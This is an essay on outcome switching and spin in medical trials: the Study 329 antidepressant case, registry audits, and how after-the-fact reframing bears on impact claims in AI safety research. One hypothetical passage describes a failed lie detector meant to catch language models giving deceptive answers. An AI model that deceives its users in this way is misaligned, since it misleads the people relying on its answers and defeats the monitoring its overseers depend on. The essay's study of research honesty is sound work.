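# Outcome switching and spin in medicine and social science, and what they predict about impact claims in AI safety research

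## What outcome switching and spin are, and why a dated record exposes them

Outcome switching means reporting a study's results on different measures from the ones its authors named beforehand, without telling the reader. Spin is reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant, whatever the author's motive. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have measured both by comparing published papers with dated records that the same authors made before they had results.

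AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, often claim that a project reduces risk and explain how. They rarely write down such a claim, with a date, before they do the work, so nobody can check it the way an auditor checks a drug trial. To see what measurements of after-the-fact relabelling in other fields can tell us about these claims, we have to start with drug trials, which have the best vocabulary and records.

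### Outcomes, p-values and null results

A clinical trial assigns people to a treatment or a comparison group and measures what happens to them. Each thing the researchers measure is an outcome, which drug regulators often call an "endpoint". The primary outcome is the measure they name in advance as the main test of their question, and the secondary outcomes are the others they name. According to *Secondary outcome measure*, a glossary entry from NCATS, a US government centre for translational medicine, secondary outcomes can add information about a therapy but count for less in judging its expected main effect. NCATS's *Study outcome measurement* says that investigators must plan all of these measures before the study begins, and that a secondary outcome cannot replace the primary one when a company seeks approval to sell a drug.

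Most trials use a significance test to judge whether a difference between the groups reflects more than luck. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, explains that researchers begin with the null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on the chosen outcome. Even if that is true, the two groups will differ a little by luck. The p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the null hypothesis were true. When p falls below a threshold, usually 0.05, the researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant.

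So a useless drug will pass a single test about one time in twenty. (People often misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the drug is useless.) The 0.05 threshold is a convention. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association, recount a colleague's complaint that colleges teach the number because journals use it, and journals use it because colleges teach it.

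A null result does not show the expected effect, usually because it is statistically nonsignificant. It does not prove that the treatment fails, since the trial may have had too few patients, as the FDA guidance points out. A positive result is one that the authors report as supporting their hypothesis, so they can turn a null result into a positive one by reporting it differently, without changing the data.

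### One invented trial, reported several ways

Suppose a team tests a new migraine drug against a placebo. In the public registry, the team lists one primary and three secondary outcomes, all to be measured at 12 weeks. The patients also fill in six questionnaires that the team did not register. The results are as follows.

| Outcome at 12 weeks | Status in the registry | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine days per month | Primary | 0.40 |
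| Average pain per attack | Secondary | 0.03 |
| Days off work | Secondary | 0.55 |
| Painkillers taken | Secondary | 0.30 |
| Sleep quality | Unregistered | 0.04 |
| Five other questionnaires | Unregistered | all above 0.05 |

An honest report would state that the drug had no significant effect on migraine days, that the lower pain per attack might deserve its own trial, and that the sleep finding came from an unplanned measure.

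Outcome switching takes four forms. The authors could leave migraine days out of the paper (omission), report them as a secondary outcome (demotion), present pain per attack as the primary outcome (promotion), or report sleep quality without saying that it was never on the original list of outcomes (addition). One paper can easily do several of these at once, since promoting one outcome means demoting or omitting the original primary outcome.

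*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer classification that also covers changes in the time of measurement, such as when a primary outcome due at 24 hours is reported at 1 hour. In effect, the researchers have omitted one outcome and added another under the same name. Similar substitutions can go unnoticed when researchers change the definition of the outcome or the questionnaire used to measure it, or when they switch from average scores to the share of patients who "responded".

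Not every change of outcome is suspect. A declared change is a change to a specified outcome that the report discloses, with the reason. The EQUATOR Network's *Changes to trial protocol* explains the rule on such changes in CONSORT, the standard checklist for trial reports, and reprints a good example from a 2001 paper. The investigators had chosen death from any cause as their primary outcome. During a masked analysis, which did not reveal who had received which treatment, the monitoring board saw that too few patients were dying for the trial to give an answer at its planned size. The steering committee therefore added a second primary outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart disease, and the paper explained all of this. The change was acceptable because the committee made it without knowing which group was doing better. If the committee had known, it could have picked the outcome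 that made the drug look better, and the same disclosure would reassure a reader much less.

Spin can occur even when no outcome has been switched. The authors in our migraine example might keep migraine days as the primary outcome, report p = 0.40 in a table, and then begin their conclusion by saying that the drug relieved pain. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* uses a definition by Boutron and colleagues that covers such strategies "from whatever motive", and sorts them into three kinds. Authors may focus on a significant result elsewhere, such as a secondary outcome, a subgroup, or the treated patients' improvement since the start of the trial (which placebo patients often show too). They may interpret a nonsignificant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well or that a harm is absent. Or they may stress the benefit,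 whether or not they mention the primary result.

Definitions of these terms vary. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, advice from a dental-implant journal's statisticians, counts selective outcome reporting as a type of spin. Keeping the two separate seems more useful because detecting them requires different evidence. A reader can often detect spin by comparing a paper's conclusion with its tables, but can't detect a well-executed switch from the paper alone.

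Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) defines HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", as presenting a hypothesis based on or informed by one's results as if one had held it beforehand. The migraine paper would be an example if its introduction read "we expected the drug to soften attacks rather than prevent them" when nobody on the team had expected this. *The Costs of HARKing* compares the practice to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn, paints targets around the bullet holes and then shows his friends how well he shoots.

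Researchers disagree about how much harm HARKing does. Kerr suspected that its costs exceed its benefits but conceded that the question was complex and needed research. Rubin (2019) argued that each of the twelve costs Kerr proposed was misconceived, misattributed to HARKing, short of evidence, or proposed without accounting for peer review and public access to data and materials. Rubin is partly right, because a reader with the full data can judge a hypothesis on its merits regardless of when its author thought of it. But this defence depends on the data being available, and it does little to address omission, because the reader does not know that the missing outcome exists.

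### Why free choice among outcomes misleads

The arithmetic is short. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the team tests several independent outcomes, meaning that the result on one gives no information about the result on another. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. With k outcomes, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, and the chance that at least one comes out "significant" is whatever remains:

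1 − 0.95^k

With one outcome, the chance of a false positive is 5%. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* calculates that the chance of at least one rises to 9.75% with two outcomes, 14.26% with three, 22.62% with five and 40.13% with ten. The migraine team had ten measures, counting the questionnaires. If it can choose its main outcome after seeing the results, it has about a 40% chance of having a statistically significant result to report for a drug that does nothing, and the team's paper will still report a p-value below 0.05 as though the error rate were 5%.

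The 40% figure counts false findings in either direction, including ones that make the drug look harmful. The FDA guidance counts only errors in the drug's favour, which happen 2.5% of the time on a single test. This gives about 22% for ten independent outcomes, which is probably the fairer figure for a team looking for good news. Outcomes in a real trial also tend to move together (patients with less pain take fewer painkillers), which can reduce the inflation without removing it.

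A list of outcomes understates the number of choices, because each outcome may have several time points, subgroups and definitions. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 study that applied eight definitions of a bleeding outcome to the data from one randomized trial. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio (where 1 means no difference between the two groups) ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. Someone free to choose the definition could have reported either a dramatic effect or none, though the study did not show that the original investigators had chosen selectively.

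The simplest correction for testing many outcomes, the Bonferroni method, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten outcomes, each needs a p-value of 0.005 or lower, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding just under 5%. Pain per attack, at p = 0.03, would fail. But a reader who sees only the winning outcome doesn't know how many tests were run, and has to find that number outside the paper to apply the correction.

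### Registries, and the three things an audit needs

Trial registries began partly as a service to patients. A US law of 1997 called for a public source of information on trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The resulting registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on 29 February 2000, according to *History, Policies, and Laws*, a timeline on its website. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Update on Trials Registration* that decisions about care should rest on all the evidence, not just on the trials that authors and editors chose to publish. In 2007 the US Congress required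 more trials to be registered and added fines of up to $10,000 a day.

The editors adopted a minimum record of 20 fields, drawn up under the World Health Organization. The fields include the target sample size, the sponsor, the primary outcome and the key secondary outcomes, each outcome with its time of measurement ("blood pressure at 12 months"). The registry, not the investigator, sets the registration date. No field is set aside for the hypothesis, so a registry works better against outcome switching than against HARKing. Social scientists have tried to fill that gap with a broader form of preregistration, a dated public record of hypotheses, outcomes or analyses made before anyone sees the data. Economists often write a pre-analysis plan, which also fixes the statistical tests. Some journals go further with registered reports, accepting an article in principle before its results exist.

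An auditor checking for outcome switching needs a statement of the planned outcomes dated before the results, the later report, and a rule for comparing the two.

The dated statement must come from before the trial began, because investigators can later edit a registry entry to match the paper. ClinicalTrials.gov never removes a record and keeps every past version public, so readers can check for such changes (*ClinicalTrials.gov Background*). In *COMPare*, an audit of trials in leading medical journals, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked first for a protocol (the full trial plan) from before the trial began. If they found none, they used the last entry in the registry's archive from before the start.

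Deciding what counts as a switch takes judgement. Goldacre and colleagues did not require identical wording, and they counted a declared change as correct reporting without judging the reason for it. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* separately counted trials that investigators had registered after they started. If a registered outcome was too vague to test and the paper's outcome was only a more precise version of it, the study classified this as "imprecise outcome registration" rather than switching. If the migraine team had registered "improvement in migraine", almost any of its ten measures would have fitted, and no auditor could have faulted the choice.

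Even a clear mismatch doesn't prove bias, because the record shows that something changed but not why. According to Prieto and colleagues, whether a change reflects bias depends on when and why it was made, whether the authors disclosed it, and how it relates to the results.

### Claims about impact

An impact claim is a statement that a piece of research produces, or will produce, a stated benefit in the world. It relies on a theory of impact, also called a theory of change, which describes the steps by which the research is supposed to produce that benefit. In AI safety, the theory may be that the work helps directly, by solving part of the safety problem, or indirectly, for example by training people or informing policy.

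Suppose a team sets out to build a lie detector for language models, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags answers the model has represented as false. The team's theory of impact is that the detector will work, developers will run it on the systems they sell, and it will catch deceptive answers before they do damage. After a year, the detector performs no better than chance on any model outside its training set. In its final report, the team writes that the project was valuable because it trained two junior researchers and warned regulators that such monitoring is not ready.

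Both benefits may be real. If the team named them in its grant application, it is following its plan. If the team writes that it hoped for a working detector, failed, and achieved only these smaller gains, that is equivalent to a declared change. But if it settled on the indirect route after the detector failed, to make the year look worthwhile, that is impact rationalization, which means choosing or changing a theory of impact after the work is done to make the work appear worth doing.

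An outsider who has only the final report cannot tell these apart. An auditor would need the dated application, and it would have to state an aim specific enough that the project could fail to meet it. A promise that the project "will contribute to the safe development of AI" would fit the working detector, the two trained researchers and the warning to regulators equally well.

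## Study 329: an antidepressant trial reported on new outcomes

Something close to the invented migraine trial happened with a real drug. In April 1994 SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began testing its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil or Seroxat, on adolescents. A 2001 paper on this trial, Study 329, concluded that the drug worked. In 2015 a second team analysed the same data and concluded that the trial had not shown that the drug worked.

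### What the protocol named and what the paper reported

Twelve psychiatric centres in North America enrolled 275 adolescents who had been depressed for at least eight weeks. The investigators randomly assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking. ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, so the dated record of the planned outcomes is the protocol in the company's files.

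The reanalysis, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), lists the outcomes in that protocol. Both primary outcomes used the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), on which a higher score means worse depression. One was the change in total score by the end of week eight. The other was the share of patients who "responded", meaning they finished with a score of 8 or less, or at least halved their starting score. The secondary outcomes included changes in the depression items of a diagnostic interview (the K-SADS-L), in the Clinical Global Impression (CGI), an overall rating of the patient's condition, and in three questionnaires about daily functioning, self-perception and the impact of sickness. The protocol also listed predictors of response and the number of patients who relapsed in a later maintenance phase.

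Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and 21 co-authors published the results in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* in July 2001. The reanalyst John Nardo reprints their abstract in his post *study 329 vi* (1boringoldman, 2015). The abstract correctly names the two primary outcomes, then reports that paroxetine did significantly better than placebo on four measures, none of them a primary outcome. It concludes that paroxetine is "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents".

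| Measure with a significant result in the 2001 abstract | Nearest outcome in the protocol |
|---|---|
| Low final HAM-D score (the cut-off of 8 alone) | Response: a score of 8 or less, or a halved score |
| HAM-D item on depressed mood | Change in total HAM-D score |
| K-SADS-L item on depressed mood | Change in the K-SADS-L depression items |
| CGI score of 1 or 2 (the two best ratings) | Change in CGI |

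All four measures came from scales already in the protocol, which made the additions hard to spot. The first is especially easy to mistake for a primary outcome, because it is the definition of response with one of its two criteria removed. Le Noury and colleagues found the four measures in the company's internal report and in the paper, but not in any version of the protocol, although the company had amended the protocol on other points. No other outcome in the paper was significant.

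The abstract gave no result for either primary outcome. The p-values in the paper's tables were 0.11 for response and 0.13 for the change in score, both above the 0.05 threshold. Keller and his co-authors kept the primary outcomes as primary, but they added new outcomes without saying so and wrote a conclusion that depended on them. The paper therefore contains both outcome switching and spin.

### Why the same data gave opposite conclusions

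The reanalysis was part of an initiative called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT), in which researchers publish trials that sponsors left unpublished and republish ones they consider misreported. The team submitted its own analysis plan to GSK in October 2013, and GSK approved it that December. The team planned to assess efficacy using the outcomes in the original protocol.

Neither drug did significantly better than placebo on any of those outcomes, primary or secondary. HAM-D scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (P = 0.20), so patients on placebo improved about 85% as much as those on paroxetine.

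Nardo's post attributes the disagreement to the choice of outcomes, since the data were the same and differences in method don't explain the result. The original authors largely agree, pointing out that the reanalysts found no discrepancies between their own analyses and those in the company's report, and that the dispute about efficacy depends on whether the added measures count.

The abstract includes four added outcomes, but in *Study 329: Response to Keller & Colleagues*, a letter from the reanalysis team, Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016) count 19 measures added to the original eight. These were added at various times, some after the investigators had learned who was taking which drug. (The eight presumably exclude the question of what predicts response, which is not a measure of patients' health.) A useless drug tested on k independent outcomes has a 1 − 0.95^k chance of at least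 one significant result, which is 34% for eight outcomes and 75% for 27. If we count only errors in the drug's favour, the chances are 18% and 50%.

The true figures are lower because these outcomes are correlated, as they are in most trials. A teenager whose mood improves for any reason will probably score better on the HAM-D, the interview and the doctor's overall rating. How much lower the figures are depends on the strength of the correlations, which would have to be calculated from the patient data. But 27 measures ranging from mood to daily functioning are unlikely to be so closely correlated that they amount to a single test.

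Luck could more easily produce four significant results in 27 tests when the measures are correlated, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the tests were independent, luck should produce one or two significant results, and four or more would turn up less than 5% of the time. Two of the four successes here are single questions about depressed mood, asked of the same patients in the same week, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

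The authors also did not correct for the number of tests, and the protocol had not called for it. Nardo argues that any standard correction would have eliminated the positive findings. With 27 tests, the Bonferroni method requires a p-value below about 0.002. Jureidini and colleagues add that the protocol's statistical method required a test across all three groups before any two were compared. They also report that the four measures reached significance at week eight but at none of the seven earlier weekly assessments. This last objection seems weaker, because week eight was the endpoint named in advance.

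### The original authors' defence

In January 2016, ten of the 22 authors answered the reanalysis in *Re: Restoring Study 329* (Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, 2016). They accept that both primary outcomes missed significance. They explain that they designed the trial in 1991 and 1992, and that by the time they analysed it, specialists in childhood depression had agreed that the HAM-D measured mood poorly in younger patients. They say the academic authors, not the company, therefore added other measures of depression as secondary outcomes before breaking the blind and learning who had taken what. The company's internal report also mentions an "analysis plan" drawn up about two months before the blind was broken.

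They also argue that researchers often report secondary outcomes when a primary one fails, and that their paper kept primary and secondary outcomes separate. They consider their conclusion justified given what psychiatrists knew in 2001, because the results tended to favour the drug, several reached significance, and trials in adults had already found that paroxetine worked.

The critics reply that nobody has produced the plan. Jureidini and colleagues say they asked for it repeatedly, but neither GSK nor Keller's group supplied it. According to the reanalysis, the company never submitted the new outcomes to the ethics board that oversaw the trial. The critics also doubt that problems with the HAM-D explain the changes, because two of the four successful new measures came from the HAM-D and none of the discarded secondary outcomes did.

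A dated copy of the plan would answer the most serious charge, that someone added measures after seeing which ones favoured the drug, much as masking protected the committee that changed the heart trial's primary outcome. But it would not justify the paper's conclusion. Even if all 27 measures were fixed before the blind was broken, somebody chose afterwards to report four successes in the abstract instead of the two primary outcomes. The abstract names two primary outcomes but never reports their results. Keller and colleagues write that the abstract makes the failure of these outcomes clear, but a reader would have to notice that the results are missing.

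GSK seems to have interpreted the trial differently from the paper. According to Healy (2015), in *Study 329: MK, HK, SK and GSK*, the company described the study as negative when it submitted the trial to the FDA in 2002, and the FDA agreed. Healy is one of the reanalysts and a committed critic of the company, but the claim can be checked against the regulatory filing, and Keller's group did not contest it in their 2016 letter.

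### Harms, and the reanalysts' own interests

The two sides disagree more about side effects, and the protocol does less to settle that disagreement. It specified mainly descriptive statistics for comparing harms and named no coding dictionary, the list of standard terms that coders use to classify what doctors write in their notes. The company's coders had filed suicidal thoughts and behaviour under "emotional lability". The reanalysts reviewed the case records of 93 patients, about a third of the total, who had dropped out or become suicidal, and recoded the events in terms closer to the interviewers' own words. They reported clinically significant increases in suicidal thoughts and behaviour and other serious events on paroxetine, and in heart problems on imipramine.

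Keller and colleagues object that the 93 patients were not a random sample, that the coders knew who had taken which drug, and that the new count included the weeks when patients were coming off treatment. Jureidini and colleagues reply that both coders were blind to treatment and that their claim of under-reporting does not depend on those 93 patients.

The original authors also cite an FDA analysis that found roughly double the risk of suicidal events on drugs in paroxetine's class across trials in young people, but no significant increase in Study 329 alone. The Study 329 result is poor reassurance because its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 33.21. The trial was compatible with anything from less than half the risk on paroxetine to 33 times the risk.

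Some of the reanalysts declared competing interests in the paper. Healy had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in lawsuits over paroxetine and similar antidepressants. A law firm had paid Jureidini for expert analysis of GSK documents in a class action over Study 329 itself. Healy and Le Noury had founded RxISK, and some of the team were discussing a book about the case with a publisher.

These interests do little to weaken the efficacy findings, because the reanalysts used outcomes that other people had chosen two decades earlier, and Keller and colleagues report the same failure on the primary outcomes. Anyone can also check the work against the files that the reanalysts deposited in a public archive as *Data from: Restoring Study 329* (2016). Coding the harms takes more judgement, so readers have to trust the reanalysts more. Keller and colleagues quote Jureidini's admission to a reporter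 that "[w]e can't protect ourselves completely from our own biases."

Evidence from other trials gives little support to the 2001 conclusion. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents*, a review of earlier reviews, reports a pooled analysis by Cipriani and colleagues covering 5,260 depressed young people and 14 antidepressants. Paroxetine's estimated advantage was 0.16 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a large benefit (0.86) to a moderate disadvantage (0.54). Fluoxetine (Prozac) had an advantage of 0.51, with an interval that excluded zero. Paroxetine may still have a modest benefit, and news stories that call it "ineffective" based on the reanalysis overstate what a null result shows.

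### The paper's history since 2001

According to Healy, the medical journal *JAMA* rejected the paper before the psychiatric journal accepted it despite its referees' doubts. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a critical article on industry ghostwriting, reports that a writer at a medical communications company produced all the drafts from a summary of the trial report, with limited input from the named authors. It also reports that the drug company sent the published paper to doctors. Nine of the paper's authors deny that any part of the process amounted to ghostwriting.

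New York State's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*. In July 2012 the company pleaded guilty to federal charges and agreed to pay $3 billion in a criminal and civil settlement. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* reports that the charges included unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents, and that the government alleged GSK had helped prepare, publish and distribute a misleading journal article, the 2001 paper.

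The paper stayed in print without any notice attached. *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (Murgatroyd, 2026) lists formal requests for retraction in 2009, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2023. The document is a complaint against the journal by George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who has represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil. Brown University refused to support a retraction when campaigners asked in 2011. The campaigners told The Brown Daily Herald (2013) that Brown did not reply to a second request, made after the settlement. Other researchers have cited the paper 451 times, some of them approvingly.

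On 8 September 2025 Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern to the article, warning readers that its reliability is in question. Murgatroyd and Jureidini believe the lawsuit prompted the notice, and the journal would not comment on the timing. The review behind the notice probably began before the suit, since Murgatroyd said in March 2026 that it was entering its ninth month. Peter Doshi, the *BMJ* editor who founded RIAT, complained that the journal did not explain in the notice what the concerns are.

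A judge in Washington, DC dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that the judge found Murgatroyd lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown that a journal article is a consumer good under the city's consumer protection law. The ruling did not address whether the paper was accurate, and it left Murgatroyd free to sue again, which he has since done. Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* reports that the new suit makes a narrower demand, asking Elsevier to attach a corrective notice that customers would see before paying for the article.

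The journal's review still appears to be open. Retraction Watch had reported no retraction or other outcome by late June 2026, and no news of one has emerged since.

### From one trial to ordinary research

We know this much about Study 329 because lawsuits made the company's documents public and a determined group of critics spent years studying them. Hardly any other trial gets this much scrutiny, and this one got it because people already suspected that something was wrong. Healy has called it "standard industry practice". He may be right, but we can't judge the average trial from one that became famous for being bad.

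The incentives were unusual too. GSK stood to sell more of a drug it already made, and it could pay a professional writer and send the article to doctors. An academic with a null result and no product wants a publication or the next grant, and may be tempted to switch outcomes less often, or just as often but less skilfully. We also can't tell from the documents what anyone intended. Nardo thinks there are too many signs of intention for it to have been a mistake, but he concedes that nobody can really know what went on among the people involved. To find out how common outcome switching is, researchers have to choose trials without regard to their reputation and compare each one with its own dated record.

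## Audits that compare trial registries with published papers

In the autumn of 2015, the COMPare project at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine checked all 67 trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals against the trials' own plans. The journals were the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Unlike the critics of Study 329, the COMPare team didn't select particular trials, so its results are evidence about ordinary practice, at least in leading journals.

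All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, the checklist that requires authors to disclose changes of outcome. Goldacre and colleagues were therefore holding the journals to a rule they had apparently accepted, although one journal later denied having accepted it.

### How COMPare coded a trial

The team worked through each trial in the same order.

1. One researcher collected the paper, its appendices, the registry entry and the protocol, and from these established which outcomes the investigators had named before the trial began.
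2. The researcher entered every one of those outcomes on a data sheet.
3. The researcher then read the paper and appendices in full and marked each planned outcome as reported in its planned role, reported in a different role (a primary outcome presented as secondary, for instance) or missing.
4. The researcher listed every outcome in the paper that was not in the plan, and noted whether the authors had told readers it was new.
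5. A second researcher checked the sheet, and a senior academic repeated the whole extraction in a meeting. If nobody could find a planned outcome, they searched the paper for key terms and went through all its results tables.

COMPare took between one and seven hours to check each trial. Much of that time went on details a casual reader would miss, because the same measure taken at a different time counts as a separate outcome. In a trial of a hepatitis C drug, for example, the investigators registered the share of patients with no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended, but published the share with no detectable virus in the fourth week of a 12-week treatment. COMPare coded the registered outcome as missing. The NEJM's editors told journalists that COMPare was mistaken and that the result was in the paper, apparently because they had confused the two time points.

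Whenever the team found an undeclared discrepancy, it sent the journal a letter for publication. The letters listed what was missing or new and did not comment on the authors' motives. In a letter about an NEJM trial of nicotinamide for preventing skin cancer, Drysdale, Dale and Goldacre enclosed a corrected results table, marked "data not reported" wherever the paper lacked a planned result. The team later dropped these tables as impractical.

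### How often outcomes change

The investigators in the 67 trials had named 97 primary outcomes. They reported 74 (76%) as primary and four as secondary, and left out 19. Of the 818 secondary outcomes, they reported 450 (55%) as planned. They also added 365 outcomes, about five per trial, without saying these were new.

In all, 58 trials (87%) needed a correction letter, but only 13 (19%) had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a trial "switched outcomes". The results can therefore sound alarming or reassuring depending on which figure someone quotes.

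The count of new outcomes depends heavily on the rule about time points. Investigators in one *BMJ* trial measured depression and anxiety at six follow-up visits over two years but had not registered the times. COMPare counted 21 new outcomes in that trial, out of 25 for the whole journal, according to Goldacre and colleagues' companion paper on researchers' replies. The investigators complained that this exaggerated the problem. Their objection was reasonable for the total, but a researcher who can choose among six visits after seeing the results does have more chances to find a significant result.

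Other researchers had been doing similar audits for more than a decade. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) obtained the protocols of 102 trials from Danish ethics committees, because few trials were in registries at the time. They found that 62% of the trials had at least one primary outcome that was changed, introduced or omitted in the published papers.

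Five years later, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) were able to check 323 trials against registries in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*. Only 147 had an adequate entry, meaning one that was made before the trial ended and clearly stated the primary outcome. In 46 of these (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one.

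Goldacre and colleagues summarise a 2015 systematic review of 27 audits. The median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was again 31%, and the middle half of the audits ranged from 17% to 45%. Prieto and colleagues cite a larger 2023 meta-analysis of 89 articles, which also found discrepancies in primary outcomes in about a third of trials (between 29% and 37%), and in secondary outcomes in between 50% and 75%.

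Recent audits have examined studies other than randomized trials. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, published in the *BMJ*, covers 124 studies in which researchers compared people who received a treatment with people who did not, but did not assign the treatment themselves. The researchers had registered all of these studies within a month of starting them. Nguyen, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias*, examined interrupted time series, in which researchers track a measure such as monthly antibiotic prescriptions before and after a policy change and compare the later results with what they would have expected from the earlier trend. The team compared published protocols with the later results papers.

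An audit can measure how often outcomes change, whether the changes favour significant results, and whether the authors disclose them. A high figure for one does not imply a high figure for the others.

| Audit | How often outcomes changed | Direction of the changes | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPare (67 trials) | 19% of trials for primary outcomes, 87% for any outcome | Not measured | Authors declared 14% of added outcomes as new |
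| Cohort studies (124) | 48% of studies, primary outcomes only | 44 of 57 assessable studies favoured significance | Authors of 2 of the 60 studies with a switch explained it |
| Interrupted time series (42 studies assessed) | 74% of studies, 52% of outcomes | Uncertain | Authors justified 28% of discrepancies |

### Why the rates vary so much

Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 review of 37 surveys and systematic reviews in which rates of inconsistent outcome reporting ranged from 14% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from the auditors' choices, though researchers in different fields surely behave differently too.

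Auditors first decide what counts as a change. An audit that looks at every outcome will find more discrepancies than one that looks only at primary outcomes, since a typical COMPare trial had one or two primary outcomes and about twelve secondary ones. Auditors also differ on small changes. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* separates "minor" switching, such as rewording the primary outcome or choosing one from a registered list of several, from "major" switching, such as promoting a secondary outcome. An auditor who counts only major switches will not count choosing the best of three registered primary outcomes, even though that could be as misleading as promoting a secondary one.

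Which version of the registry entry an auditor uses can matter even more. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (Jerčić Martinić-Cezar, Pranić and colleagues, 2026) compared the first registry entry with the last, and the last with the published paper. Investigators changed the primary outcome between the first and last entries in 49 of the 57 trials that could be compared (86%), but between the last entry and the paper in only 8 of 45 (18%). An auditor who used only the last entry would miss the earlier changes and conclude that transfusion researchers mostly stick to their plans. Some of the 49 changes will have been honest amendments or added detail, and the study did not try to separate these from suspicious ones.

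*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (Vuković and Pranić, 2025) compared published papers with the latest registry entry. Primary outcomes were consistent in 77.5% of the 258 anaesthesia trials, close to COMPare's 76%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because COMPare used plans from before the trials began and measured the share of outcomes, not of trials.

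Vague plans lower the measured rate of outcome switching, because an auditor can't fault a choice that the registry entry left open. In the *BMJ* study of cohort studies, researchers had completely specified their primary outcomes in only 30 of the 124 registry entries (24%). A complete entry had to state the variable, the form in which it would be analysed (such as change since the start), the statistic used to summarise each group, and the time of measurement. *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions*, an earlier conference abstract by Song, Jespersen and colleagues with preliminary figures from the same study, reports that researchers most often failed to define the summary statistic.

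Nguyen and colleagues found that almost 30% of the outcomes in their sample were too vague to check. One team had planned to count "the number of antibiotics prescriptions" and then reported separate figures for amoxicillin, cephalexin, ciprofloxacin and others. The protocol didn't show whether the team had always intended to report those drugs, so Nguyen and colleagues left such outcomes out of their discrepancy rate. This was reasonable, but the rate of 52% therefore applies only to outcomes precise enough to check, and there may be more switching among the others.

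Missing plans also limit what these audits can show. Prieto and colleagues describe a review of 600 trials in which the reviewers could find a registry entry or protocol for only 123. They judged that 110 of those 123 (89%) had no risk of biased reporting of the primary outcome. Investigators who leave a findable plan may well be more careful than those who don't, so this result may not apply to the other 477 trials, which the reviewers couldn't check against a plan.

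It is hard to say how much of the remaining variation reflects real differences between fields. The same review by Prieto and colleagues gives a rate of 18% for an audit of cancer trials and 88% for an audit of stroke trials. The stroke audit counted several kinds of ambiguous reporting as well as switches, so we can't infer from the gap that stroke researchers are less honest. Outcome switching still seems to be widespread. Tricco, Cogo and colleagues found it even among systematic reviewers, who check other researchers' reporting, in their 2016 paper, *A third of systematic reviews changed or did not specify the primary outcome*.

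### Whether the changes favour significant results

A trial team may drop an outcome because the equipment broke or too few patients had the event in question. If all switching had such causes, it would not make treatments look better than they are. To check whether switching does make them look better, auditors compare the p-values of outcomes that gained prominence with those of outcomes that lost it. They can do this for only some changes, because an outcome missing from the paper usually has no published p-value.

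Most of the changes that auditors could assess favoured significant results. Mathieu and colleagues could assess 23 discrepancies, of which 19 (83%) favoured significant results. Prieto and colleagues cite an audit of 180 trials in high-impact journals, where the figure was 54 of 82 (66%). In the cohort studies it was 44 of 57 (77%). The figure in the 2015 systematic review was lower, about half of the trials in the eight audits that examined this.

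Careless switching could favour significance more than half the time, so 50% is the wrong baseline for these percentages. The cohort auditors counted a study as favouring significance if the research team had introduced or promoted a significant primary outcome, or demoted a nonsignificant one. If most of the outcomes a team measured were significant, swapping them at random would usually produce a significant primary outcome, and the auditors would count this as favouring significance. To work out how often carelessness alone would produce such a result, we would need the p-values of all the outcomes the team could have chosen, which the published papers lack.

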